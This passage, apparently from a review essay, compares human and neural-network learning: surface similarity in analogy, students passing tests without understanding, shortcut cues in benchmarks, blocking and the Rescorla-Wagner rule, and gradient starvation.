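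Now suppose the owners of six cars take turns choosing at random from nine mechanics. The chance that the first three owners get the three most experienced mechanics, in order of experience, is 1/(9 × 8 × 7), or 1 in 504. A student may remember the right example and formula but still use six for n, because n was the number of cars last time, and get 1 in 120. In the new problem, the mechanics play the role that the cars played before, so n should be nine.

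This result makes a wrong answer harder to interpret. A student who gets the second problem wrong may not have thought of the earlier example, or may have thought of it and been misled by its objects. Researchers can sometimes distinguish these cases from the student's working, but not from a right-or-wrong score alone.

### What expertise changes

In 1988, Laura Novick gave more and less expert solvers a mathematics problem after they had worked on others. Some of the earlier problems resembled the new one only on the surface, and others only in structure. Both groups tended to think first of the superficially similar ones, but the more expert solvers abandoned them sooner and were more likely to benefit from a problem with the same structure. So expertise doesn't necessarily stop misleading examples from coming to mind, but it helps people reject them. The physicist J.L. likewise checked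 her first idea about the falling block before using it.

Knowing a principle doesn't always prevent errors of this kind. The dissertation *Abstract knowledge and reliance on similarity in statistical problem solving* reports experiments in which some people first gained an abstract understanding of elementary probability or rules of inference. They still solved new problems by analogy with an earlier example, and there is evidence that the example sometimes made their performance worse, an effect called negative transfer.

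Students also rely on resemblance when they choose an example to work from. In *Selecting analogous problems*, students did better with examples whose solutions were more inclusive, but they chose examples by how similar the problems seemed. Mathematics majors were better than others at picking an example with exactly the same structure over a less inclusive one. But when no example had the same structure, they were no more likely than others to pick the more inclusive one.

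### When the story is a good guide

Going by a problem's story can be sensible, because stories and solution methods often go together in textbooks. Blessing (1992) points out in *How Content Affects the Categorization and Problem Solving of Algebra Word Problems* that someone who speaks of a "river current problem" is using shorthand for a method. From this superficial-sounding label, an experienced solver knows to multiply rate by time to get distance, and to take the current into account when working out the boat's actual speed.

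Blessing and Ross (1994), in *Problem Content Affects the Categorization and Solutions of Problems*, tested how much experienced solvers use this link. Their participants were university students who had graduated from a selective high school for mathematics and science. The researchers wrote algebra problems in sets of three that needed the same calculation but told different stories. In one version from one set, two drivers start 72 and 100 miles from Los Angeles at the same time and arrive together. The closer driver goes 27 miles per hour, and the solver must find the other's speed. In the neutral version, two archers shoot arrows at a target. In the misleading version, two investors need $72 and $100 more to reach their first thousand, which suggests a problem about interest.

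In the first experiment, 12 people read each problem one phrase at a time. After each phrase, they said what type of problem it was and what they expected to come next. In the second, 24 others solved the problems.

| | Typical story (drivers) | Neutral story (archers) | Misleading story (investors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the problem read before identifying its type | 29% | 55% | 79% |
| Correctly identified by the end | 48 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
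| Average score for the solution (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Minutes to reach an equation | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.63 |

The typical story helped people recognise a problem much sooner, but they solved it only about 8 seconds faster than with the neutral story, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The misleading story slowed them by about 26 seconds per problem compared with the neutral story. On problems as simple as these, relying on the story would probably save time only if misleading stories were rare, as they are in ordinary textbooks.

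In Blessing and Ross (1996), *Content Effects in Problem Categorization and Problem-Solving*, people were also better at solving problems with typical stories than with neutral ones. The benefit was clearer when Blessing and Ross added irrelevant details, such as how far each driver's conference was from a beach. Another 16 graduates of the same school scored 0.66 on these longer problems with typical stories and 0.58 with neutral ones. Two algebra teachers talking through the problems also spent less of their time on irrelevant details when the story was typical. One recognised an interest problem early and decided to ignore a 7% return on a savings account.

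The same habit becomes a shortcut if the solver relies on it alone. A student who always chose a method from the story would do well on the textbook and on an exam with similar problems, but would fail on the investors problem. The experienced solvers weren't following this rule, since they still identified the correct type for 35 of the 48 misleading problems. They seem to have used the story for a first guess and corrected it as they read on. In the other 13 cases, they did not find the right type even after reading the whole problem.

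### Evidence that people retrieve by structure

Research outside the laboratory, including work by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, suggests that people often produce analogies based on deep structure. Dunbar's group then investigated why laboratory results differed. When they asked people to create their own analogies for a problem, most of the analogies had little surface similarity to it and relied on a complex underlying structure. When people had to retrieve examples the experimenters had supplied, surface similarity largely determined which ones they retrieved.

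The difference therefore seems to depend more on the task than on whether people are in a laboratory. Someone who produces an analogy can draw on anything they know, including subjects they understand well, and can discard weak analogies before speaking. In a study like Gick and Holyoak's, the researchers look for people's use of one particular story, which they have read only once. But a count of the analogies people offer doesn't show which memories came to mind first. Someone may think of several superficial matches and mention only the best analogy, much as Novick's more expert solvers rejected their first ideas.

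Raynal, Clément and Sander challenge the laboratory result itself. They report that people can retrieve a story with the same structure and a different surface more readily than one with a similar surface and a different structure. Earlier experiments may have found otherwise because their surface matches also shared some structure with the new story, which would have made surface similarity look more powerful than it is.

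*Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches* describes two experiments designed to remove this confusion. In one comparison, the surface match shared objects and simple relations with the new story but not its overall structure. For the medical puzzle, this might be a story about a doctor who aims rays at a tumour to photograph it. People retrieved such stories more often than ones that shared only the structure. In the other, the surface match shared only objects, as in a story about a doctor who sells a ray machine, and people no longer retrieved it more often than the structural match.

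This is evidence against a general advantage for surface similarity, but it doesn't show an advantage for structural similarity, since people retrieved the two kinds of story about equally often in the second comparison. It also suggests that characters' actions matter as well as the objects in a story. An action that a story states outright is a surface feature too, because it is in the text. Two textbook problems about cars will often share actions such as driving and overtaking, and this kind of resemblance still had an advantage.

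## How students pass tests without understanding the subject

The two students who could not name an approach to Chi and colleagues' mechanics problems had both earned an A in the subject. A mark like this shows that a student's answers matched the ones the examiner wanted, but students can produce matching answers in several ways. They can adjust their answers to the marking key, practise a procedure until it works on every standard problem, work out the answer from the wording of the question, or prepare for one particular test.

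### Benny and the answer key

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a 12-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics. Erlwanger was visiting the class to help struggling children, and Benny did not seem to be one of them.

Since second grade, Benny had learned mathematics from Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which each child works alone through a fixed sequence of units. Pupils had to score at least 80% on a test to pass each skill. An aide checked their answers against a key and returned the work to them, so the teacher rarely saw it. Benny was in a small group that had completed more units than the rest of the class.

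He readily explained his methods to Erlwanger, and many of them were wrong.

| Problem | Benny's answer | Correct answer | Benny's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/10 as a decimal | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2 + 10 = 12, then add a decimal point |
| 4/11 as a decimal | 1.5 | about 0.36 | 4 + 11 = 15, then add a decimal point |
| 11/4 as a decimal | 1.5 | 2.75 | 11 + 4 = 15, then add a decimal point |
| 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 7 × 5 = 35, with two decimal places |
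| 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 3 + 4 = 7, with two decimal places |
| 7.48 − 7 | 7.41 | 0.48 | 748 − 7 = 741, with two decimal places |
| 3/10 + 4/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 | Add the top numbers |
| 2/1 + 1/2 | 1 | 2½ | Add the top numbers and the bottom numbers, giving 3/3 |

To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added its top and bottom numbers and then put in a decimal point. Because the order doesn't matter in addition, 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5. Erlwanger asked whether turning the fraction upside down made a difference, and Benny said it didn't.

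For decimals, Benny treated the digits as whole numbers, counted the decimal places in the problem, and gave the answer the same number of decimal places. This is the standard method for multiplication, so he got 0.7 × 0.5 right. He also used it for addition, where it fails. Multiplication exercises could not reveal his misunderstanding, since his answers would match those of a child who knew why the method worked.

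These rules alone can't explain how Benny passed, because many of the answers he got from them were wrong according to the key. The exercises also helped him, since many only required pupils to fill in a blank or circle an option, and a set often began with a worked example. Erlwanger watched him trace the dotted numerals in the example and then hurry through the rest. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and quickly changed his own to fit.

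The key also gave Benny a reason to keep his rules. It listed only one form of each answer, so if he wrote 2/4 instead of 1/2, the aide marked it wrong. He concluded, correctly, that an answer could be right and still not match the key. But he extended this to answers that weren't equal. He had worked out 2 + 0.8 as 1.0 and 2 + 8/10 as 2 8/10, and he believed these were two forms of the same number. He told Erlwanger that looking for the form listed in the key was "like a wild goose chase".

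A network also learns from an answer key, but its errors change its weights, whereas Benny could change his answer and keep his rule. His rule for adding decimals isn't strictly a shortcut, because it fails on ordinary exercises as well as unusual ones. He passed the tests partly by correcting his answers afterwards, which a network can't do on a standard benchmark.

Benny used his methods consistently and did not abandon them under pressure, so Erlwanger rejects the idea that he was guessing or had forgotten earlier lessons. Extra teaching did not remove these methods either. Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks, 45 minutes each time, and spent most of the visits on decimals and fractions. Five weeks later, Benny correctly converted 29/10 to 2.9 and 8/100 to 0.08, but he now said that 4/11 couldn't be converted because "you can only work with 10".

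However, Benny still thought that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. In the same interview, he accepted 0.7 as the answer to 3/10 + 4/10, which is the same sum. When Erlwanger pointed out the difference, Benny explained that one problem used decimals and the other didn't. He chose his rule by the notation, a surface feature, and saw no conflict between the two results.

Benny became less sure of his rule for adding decimals when he measured things. He was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm, and he knew that their heights added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30 cm. Erlwanger reports that Benny had found several such contradictions and seemed determined to explain them. The answer key had never had this effect, perhaps because Benny could dismiss its answer as just another way of writing his own, but could not do the same with a measured height.

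Erlwanger blames Benny's beliefs on IPI, particularly its reliance on answer keys and solitary work. The programme offered few chances to notice Benny's errors, but a study of one child can't show that the programme caused them. He might have developed similar rules in an ordinary class.

Some evidence also supports requiring students to pass a test before they move on, which is called mastery learning. Schneider and Preckel reviewed 38 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier studies) on achievement in higher education. They report that mastery learning raises achievement by 0.53 standard deviations compared with regular teaching, a medium-sized effect. This doesn't settle the question about Benny, because researchers usually measure achievement with tests, and he did well on tests.

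### Right answers without the concepts

Physics students can solve standard problems correctly and still have mistaken ideas about the forces involved. Concept inventories are multiple-choice tests designed to find such ideas. They require little calculation, and their wrong options reflect beliefs that students commonly express. In a typical question, a heavy truck collides with a small car, and students must choose which exerts the greater force on the other. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, but many students choose the truck, including some who can recite the law.

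Halloun and Hestenes developed an early test of this kind in the 1980s and found that ordinary physics courses did little to change students' beliefs about motion. Their work led to the Force Concept Inventory, which physics teachers have used widely since 1992.

Solving more practice problems may not improve understanding much. Kim and Pak tested Korean students who had solved an unusually large number of textbook problems in mechanics. Many still had the familiar conceptual difficulties, and the number of problems a student had solved was only weakly related to their understanding of the concepts. This makes sense if standard problems mainly give students practice in choosing and using equations. A student can calculate the speed of two vehicles after a collision without considering whether one pushed harder than the other.

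Recent language models don't show the same gap, at least on the tests Kortemeyer describes. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored higher on conceptual physics surveys than the average undergraduate who had completed the course, but it struggled with graphs. In 2025, GPT-5 Thinking correctly answered 24 of 26 questions (92%) on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics, which asks students to interpret graphs of motion. This score was close to its results on Kortemeyer's two final exams. Both errors involved matching a graph to the graph of its integral, such as matching velocity over time to distance travelled.

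Unlike those exams, the graph test has been public in some version since 1994, so some of its questions and answers may have been in the model's training data. Kortemeyer also had the model complete a survey of attitudes to physics five times, and it gave the expert-like response to every item each time. He doesn't take this as evidence of what the model believes, because the survey was designed for people and the model may only be reproducing response patterns it learned in training.

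### Questions that give away their answers

A multiple-choice question can contain clues to its own answer. In 1990, Katz and colleagues gave students reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, without the accompanying passages. The students still did much better than chance.

Suppose a reading test asks how the author regards an inventor, and the options are contempt, boredom, terror and qualified admiration. A student who has taken similar tests could choose "qualified admiration" without reading the passage, because exam passages seldom express the other three attitudes.

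Machine-learning researchers run similar checks, called partial-input tests. They withhold part of each item from a model, so any accuracy above chance must come from the part that remains. Geirhos and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered questions about a film without access to it. They recommend such checks before anyone credits a model with a high-level ability.

These tests show that the questions can be answered without the missing material. They don't show that students ignore the passage when they have it, or that a model ignores the film. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the clues and see whether the answers change.

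Geirhos and colleagues describe a test in which Niven and Kao had BERT, a language model from 2018, identify the correct line of reasoning in an argument. BERT seemed to have learned to reason, but looking for the word "not" was enough to beat chance on that dataset. On a version without such clues, BERT's accuracy fell to chance. BERT is long out of date, so this result is weak evidence about current models, but they can be tested the same way.

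The students could draw on general knowledge and their experience of exams, which might help them with other tests too. The model's clue, the link between "not" and the correct answer, was specific to one dataset. A person and a model may therefore both do well on incomplete questions, even though only the person's method is likely to work on other tests.

Questions without such clues are hard to write. The Winograd Schema Challenge, for example, asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Its designers wanted a test of common sense that would avoid the loopholes in the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. When language models did suspiciously well, researchers examined the questions and found more shortcuts than the designers had expected.

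Children sometimes answer a word problem from its numbers alone. In the best-known example, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the question is how old the captain is. The problem has no answer, but many primary-school children add the numbers and say 36.

A child who does this may know that the number of livestock can't determine anyone's age. School problems nearly always have an answer, and it usually depends on the numbers given, so the child may be doing what the teacher seems to want. Unlike Benny's rule for adding decimals, "combine the numbers in the most plausible way" is a shortcut in the strict sense. It works on ordinary worksheets and on tests made from similar problems, and fails only when a problem is unsolvable or includes irrelevant numbers.

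The captain problem is now a poor test for language models. It has circulated for decades, so a model could give the right response because its training data included a discussion of the trick. Testing whether a model checks that a problem makes sense requires newly written examples, along with similar problems that do have answers. Without the solvable problems, a model that called every strange story unsolvable would get a perfect score.

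### When a familiar test is replaced

Teachers can also raise scores by preparing pupils for a particular test. In 1991, Koretz and colleagues reported on an American school district where a lot depended on the results of a standardised test. When the district replaced it with another test of the same subjects, scores fell, then rose again over the next few years as the new test became familiar.

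Researchers call this score inflation, meaning that scores rise more than pupils' knowledge of the subject does. If the earlier gains had all reflected better reading or mathematics, most of them should have carried over to the new test. The drop alone isn't conclusive, because two tests of a subject never cover exactly the same material. But the later recovery is what you would expect if teachers were adapting to each test in turn.

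ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the standard test of image recognition. Researchers collected a new set of test pictures for it, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models of the time were noticeably less accurate on the new pictures, while human labellers did about equally well on both sets.

The models' scores more likely fell because small differences in how the researchers selected the pictures made the new set harder for models but not for people. If the cause had been researchers tuning their models to the old pictures, much as teachers had prepared pupils for the old test, the models with the highest scores on the old pictures should have lost much of their lead, but they mostly kept it. The similar declines in pupils' and models' scores therefore probably have different causes.

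### Surface and deep approaches to study

The idea of a surface approach to learning goes back to Marton and Säljö's 1976 report on how Swedish students read an academic text. Some tried to memorise the text, while others looked for the author's point. John Biggs later developed questionnaires that measure students' methods and motives. In this tradition, a surface approach means shallow processing with an external motive, such as passing the exam, and a deep approach means trying to understand the material out of interest in it.

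Geirhos and colleagues claim that surface learning "helps rather than hurts" on typical multiple-choice exams. This is why Bob, who learns by rote, gets a better mark than Alice in their example. Their source is Scouller (1998), *The influence of assessment method on students' learning approaches*, which surveyed 206 second-year education students who had written an essay as coursework and taken a multiple-choice exam for the same course.

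According to the study's abstract, students were more likely to take a surface approach when preparing for the exam. Those who used deep strategies tended to do worse on the exam, and those who used surface strategies tended to do worse on the essay. The exam result suggests a lower mark for Alice, but it doesn't show that Bob's method helped him. Surface and deep strategies are measured separately, and a student can use a lot of both or very little of either, so lower marks for deep strategies don't imply higher marks for surface strategies.

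In university study generally, students who take a surface approach tend to get lower marks. The table gives average effect sizes from Schneider and Preckel, where 0 means no relation to achievement. They treat values around 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| How students study | Students | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface approach | 4,838 | −0.39 | −0.55 to −0.23 |
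| Deep approach | 5,211 | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.15 |
| Strategic approach | 2,774 | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.81 |
| Learning by repetition | 3,204 | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.27 |

Students who take a strategic approach use deep or surface methods, depending on the task, to do well. This approach has by far the strongest relation to achievement. The deep approach is almost unrelated to achievement, which supports the complaint that grades often fail to reward an interest in understanding. Repetition also makes little difference, so memorising may not be what holds surface learners back. The measure of a surface approach also includes students' motives, and students may turn to a surface approach because they are already behind.

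These averages cover many kinds of assessment, so surface learning could still help on multiple-choice exams in particular. The evidence on those exams is limited and mixed, and some of it suggests that surface learners do worse even on questions that only test facts. This is too little evidence to claim that surface learning helps. A safer claim is that multiple-choice exams often fail to reward a deep approach.

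Geirhos and colleagues also say that replacing multiple-choice exams with essay questions discourages surface learning. But the 1998 study compared a multiple-choice exam with essays written as coursework, so the type of question wasn't the only difference. The essay writers also had weeks to read and think.

*The Influence of Assessment on Student Learning* (Scouller, 2000) draws on three studies that each compared a coursework essay with an exam. The exam was multiple-choice in the first study, short-answer in the second and essay-based in the third. Students reported more surface learning for the exam in all three. The type of question can't explain the difference in the third study, because students wrote essays in both cases.

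Scouller surveyed 167 third-year psychology students in Sydney and analysed the answers of 162. Of these, 104 preferred the coursework essay and 58 the exam essay. The most common complaint about the exam was that it encouraged students to reproduce information. Some of those who preferred the exam liked it for much the same reason, and one explained that students could prepare from lecture notes without working through the difficult readings.

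All three studies relied on students' own accounts of how they studied. Students may describe their coursework more favourably because they had more control over it, and most preferred it. Still, the results suggest that an essay question can also encourage memorisation if students have to answer it from memory in an hour.

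## How learning one cue prevents the learning of another

A student whose method keeps producing right answers has little reason to look for a better one. Psychologists have studied a simple form of this problem in animals since the 1960s. They arrived at essentially the same equation that engineers had already used to train neural networks.

In the best-known experiment, Leon Kamin gave rats 16 trials in which a noise preceded an electric shock. He then gave them eight trials in which the noise and a light came on together before the shock. Finally, he presented the light alone and measured how much it reduced their pressing of a bar for food, a sign of fear. His measure is 0 if a cue stops the pressing completely and 0.5 if it has no effect. These rats scored 0.45, but rats given only the eight joint trials scored about 0.05, as Seraganian (2022) recounts in *Strawman argument characterises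 critique of Kamin blocking effect*.

Both groups had experienced the light and the shock together eight times, so pairing alone can't explain the difference. Kamin called the effect blocking and suggested that animals learn about a cue only when the outcome surprises them.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation. Each cue has a strength V, which is how strongly it predicts the outcome. After a trial, the strength of each cue i that was present changes by

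ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the outcome (1 for a shock and 0 for no shock), ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, and the part in brackets is the prediction error. The cue's learning rate is the product of α_i, which depends on the cue's salience, and β, which depends on the type of outcome. Because all the cues share one error, when one cue already predicts the outcome, the error is smaller and the other cues gain less strength.

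Blocking follows when cue A already has a strength of 1 and cue B first appears beside it with a strength of 0. The prediction is 1 + 0 and the outcome is 1, so the error is zero and B's strength doesn't change, however many times the cues appear together. If the cues later appear separately, the learner expects the outcome after A but not after B. It can still recover, because an outcome after B alone produces an error of 1, which raises B's strength. But this requires feedback on trials where the cues appear separately, and ordinary training may include none.

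The rule also explains Rescorla's 1968 finding that animals learn to associate a tone with shock only if shocks are more likely with the tone than without it. The experimental box is itself a cue, present on every trial. When shocks occur without the tone, the animals learn to associate the box with shock, which partly blocks learning about the tone.

The simplest neural network, a single linear unit, learns in the same way. The unit multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results to get its output, o = Σ w_i x_i. If the desired output is d, the squared error is E = ½(d − o)², and its slope with respect to w_i is −(d − o)x_i. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step β down this slope:

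Δw_i = β(d − o)x_i

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule for equally salient cues when d = λ and x_i is 1 if cue i is present and 0 if it is absent. A more salient cue corresponds to a larger input, and doubling an input makes its contribution to the output grow four times as fast. *From Conditioning to Category Learning* (Gluck and Bower, 1988) traces the network version to Widrow and Hoff in 1960 and credits Sutton and Barto with noticing the match in 1981.

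### Overshadowing and conflicting cues

Blocking requires one cue to be trained first, but cues also compete when both are trained from the start. Suppose A and B always appear together and the outcome is always 1. Both cues start at zero, and their learning rates are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B.

| Trial | Error at the start | Strength of A afterwards | Strength of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
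| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each trial halves the error, and A always gains four times as much as B. Trained alone, B would also have reached 1, but more slowly. The reduced learning about B when it is trained with A is called overshadowing. Kamin found it when he paired the light with a much quieter noise. The rats could learn to fear the quiet noise on its own, but after training with both cues they hardly reacted to the noise.

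In the stars and moons example, suppose that position and shape are each +1 when they indicate a star and −1 when they indicate a moon, and that position has the higher learning rate. The two cues always agree in training, so the weights again end at 0.8 for position and 0.2 for shape. If a star then appears where the moons used to be, the output is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the learner answers "moon". It will follow position whenever the cues conflict.

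If the object appears in the centre, where position provides no information, shape alone gives an output of +0.2 for a star, which is weak but correct. The same learner can therefore seem to know the intended rule on a test that removes the shortcut but not on one that reverses it.

A single linear unit does eventually switch from a worse cue to a better one, however. If cue A is right on 90% of trials and cue B on all of them, A's misses keep producing errors, and with small enough learning steps the weight eventually moves to B. So this rule can't explain why Hermann and colleagues' image network relied too much on the colour of the larger circle even when that was the less reliable cue.

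### Why a second layer makes the preference stronger

An extra layer greatly magnifies a small difference in learning speed. Suppose a cue's strength is the product of two weights, one in each layer. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the stronger the cue becomes, the faster it strengthens.

If both cues start at a strength of 0.001, A's learning rate is still four times B's, and the weights change in small steps, then B's growth factor is always the fourth root of A's. When A has grown about 994-fold, to 0.994, B has grown only 5.6-fold, to 0.006. Learning then stops because the strengths add up to 1. In the single-layer unit, A ended at 0.8 and B at 0.2.

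This is a simple model of simplicity bias. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* starts from the more general result that networks with small initial weights first learn the patterns that explain most of the variation in the data. Patterns that a network drops early are hard to recover because they produce almost no activity, which makes their gradients weak. In the example, B's two weights are each only about 0.07, so they would grow slowly even if the outcome began to depend on B alone. In a single-layer unit, by contrast, a cue's starting strength doesn't affect how fast the unit learns it.

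People find it easier to learn categories that depend on one feature than categories that require them to combine several. Whether a network shows the same difference can depend on how many layers it has. In Hanson, Caglar and Hanson's *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning* (2018), a network with one hidden layer learned both kinds of category equally quickly when the stimuli were simple rectangles, while a network with three hidden layers learned the single-feature categories faster.

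With realistic faces, even the network with one hidden layer showed the difference. But the harder face categories also overlapped more, which could have slowed any learner. Still, the results show that error-correction training doesn't guarantee a human-like preference for one-feature rules, since both networks learned that way.

### Gradient starvation

Most classification networks minimise cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. With two classes, if s is the network's score in favour of the right answer, the error signal is 1/(1 + e^s). This is 0.5 when the score is 0, about 0.12 when it is 2 and about 0.007 when it is 5. So once an easy feature has raised the score on an example to 5, the other features in that example receive little more than 1% of the original signal. Unlike in blocking, the signal never reaches zero, but the network may learn the remaining features too slowly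 for them to matter.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" and showed, in a simplified setting, that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated the effect with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, their network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Its boundary ran very close to some of the points, so a small disturbance could change the network's answer. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies helped.

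They also proved a theorem for two features whose learning is linked. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* is the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training, then

dz₂*/ds₁² < 0

Making the strong feature stronger reduces how much the network ultimately learns about the weak one. The proof covers two-class tasks and networks that behave like linear functions of their weights, which is a good approximation only for extremely wide networks. The features are mathematical directions in what the network computes and need not correspond to colour, shape or anything else a person would name.

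Experiments with ordinary networks suggest that the effect extends beyond these assumptions. One used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A conventionally trained network reached 23.7% test accuracy. Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling. This stops an easy feature from making the outputs so large that the error signal vanishes. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

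The second network had learned colour too. On coloured images with no digit, both networks classified by colour and scored 9.4%. Unlike the first, the second had also learned enough about the digits to override the colour.

This is imperfect evidence of starvation, because the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images. The digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time, less often than colour did, so it made sense to rely more on colour in training. They also used the shifted test to choose the training settings, which a designer can't do without knowing what will change. Li and colleagues found with similar digits that an early preference for an easy feature doesn't always last.

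A test with photographs of celebrities avoids the first problem, because the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the hair itself was a good cue. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. A standard network was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, its worst group. A version of spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.6%.

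Starvation can also be useful. If the easy feature continues to work, ignoring the others may stop a network from learning accidental patterns in the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the harmful case to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training on the book doesn't teach it chess. They see no harm in learning to follow the arrows if the network also learns the game.

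### Error correction in human judgements

Gluck and Bower tested whether people also learn by shared error correction. University students read the charts of 250 invented patients, which showed which of four symptoms, such as stomach cramps or discoloured gums, each patient had. For each patient, the students chose between two fictitious diseases, one much rarer than the other, and were then told the correct diagnosis.

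Suppose that a quarter of patients have the rare disease and the rest have the common one, and that a symptom occurs in 60% of those with the rare disease and 20% of the others. Out of 100 patients, 15 with each disease have the symptom, so the symptom alone leaves the odds even. But many of these patients also have symptoms that point to the common disease. Error correction offsets those by giving this symptom a weight in favour of the rare one. A network trained this way will therefore overestimate the chance of the rare disease when the symptom occurs by itself.

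The students made this kind of mistake in two experiments. A third experiment, in which every patient had four symptoms, also supported the model. Gluck and Bower argue that several rival theories predict different results, including one in which people match the frequencies they have seen. However, a person who ignored how common each disease is would err in the same direction, putting the chance in the example at 75%, so the result fits the rule but doesn't prove that people use it.

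### Fifteen failures to find blocking

Researchers have reported blocking in people, rats, rabbits, honey bees and snails. But Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, found no significant blocking in any of 15 experiments with mice and rats, which they ran while looking for a reliable procedure for further research. These were nearly all the animal blocking studies the senior researcher had run or supervised since 2004, so the team had not selected only the failures. Together, the results were nearly eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

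The last experiment, with 60 rats, followed a published procedure as closely as possible. Neither group responded to the added cue in the test, so there was no response for blocking to reduce. The rats began to respond to this cue after a day of training with it alone, so they were able to learn about it. Maes and colleagues conclude that the other cue had overshadowed it equally in both groups, which is a form of cue competition other than blocking.

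Soto (2017), in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, argues that most of the failures were predictable. Some newer theories hold that animals treat similar cues as one whole, so learning about one cue transfers poorly to the pair and blocking is weaker. In ten of the experiments, both cues were sounds. In three others, the control animals barely responded to the added cue. That leaves only two surprising failures, both in mice.

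Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018) reply in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that other researchers have found blocking with pairs of sounds. The newer theories predict no blocking at all only if animals treat the sounds as almost completely fused, and the theories don't predict when this will happen. The responses in most of the experiments also didn't match the predictions of two of Soto's three models.

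Maes and colleagues estimate that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking. At exactly 70%, the chance that all ten would miss it is about six in a million. But they based the 70% estimate on effect sizes from published studies, which may be too large if failures tend to go unpublished. Soto's explanation is plausible but unproven, and he knew of no direct test of his prediction about similar cues.

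Seraganian adds that averaging over several test trials could hide blocking, since fear fades in both groups when no shock follows. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* reports that blocking occurs in mice, but that a visual cue blocks another only after prolonged training, well past the point where responses to it stop increasing. The simple rule does not explain why this extra training is needed if the response reflects the cue's strength. It also predicts that overshadowing will remain once the error is gone, but Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite animal research in which overshadowing diminished with extended training.

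Blocking is probably real, but it depends on conditions that nobody fully understands. The calculations for networks don't depend on the dispute over blocking, but the dispute does weaken the claim that cues reliably compete in all learning.

### Revaluing absent cues and reasoning about causes

*Evidence of absence* describes a typical human task in which people play a hospital inspector and rate how likely foods are to cause food poisoning. They first learn that food A makes patients ill, and then that A and B together do. If they rate B as less dangerous than a food from another pair whose foods they never saw separately, this counts as blocking.

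When the order is reversed, people first see A and B together cause illness and then see A cause it alone. In 1985, David Shanks reported that people then lower their judgement of B as a cause, although B was absent from the second stage. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't predict this because it changes only the strengths of cues that are present. Later versions of the rule can, by giving expected but absent cues a negative learning rate. People may also reason that A explains the earlier illness, which leaves less evidence that B caused it.

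Rats may also learn more about a blocked cue than their behavior shows. Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller found in 1999 that rats could start responding to a blocked cue after many trials in which the other cue occurred without the outcome. These responses should not have appeared if blocking had prevented all learning about the cue. *Classical Conditioning* also mentions signs that animals notice the blocked cue but treat it as redundant. In the zero-error example, by contrast, B has no strength, so there is no hidden learning to reveal.

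Beliefs about causes also affect blocking. If A makes patients as ill as they can get, adding B couldn't make them worse, so people can't tell from the result whether B is safe. If the illness could have got worse and didn't, B is probably harmless, provided that the effects of two bad foods add up. Maes and colleagues mention reports that even rats show less blocking after training in which combined cues have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. In 1992, Michael Waldmann and Keith Holyoak found that people showed blocking when cues were described as causes of an outcome but not when the same cues were described as its effects, though other researchers have disputed how general this finding is.

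Gluck and Bower note that animals are very slow to learn about a cue if it had no relation to the outcome when they first met it. The simple rule does not explain this, because it predicts that such a cue will end up with a strength near zero and be learned as fast as a new one. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* cites a similar effect in people. Those who had learned that colour was irrelevant to a visual judgement could go hundreds of trials without noticing that it had begun to indicate the correct answer. Weak gradients could produce this effect in a network with several layers. People may also have stopped looking at colour, or may not have needed it because they could already make the judgement.

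### Learning traps

In the experiments described so far, learners always found out the outcome of each trial. Outside the laboratory, people often learn the outcome of an option only if they risk trying it. Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis used the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists because it leads people to avoid the evidence against it.

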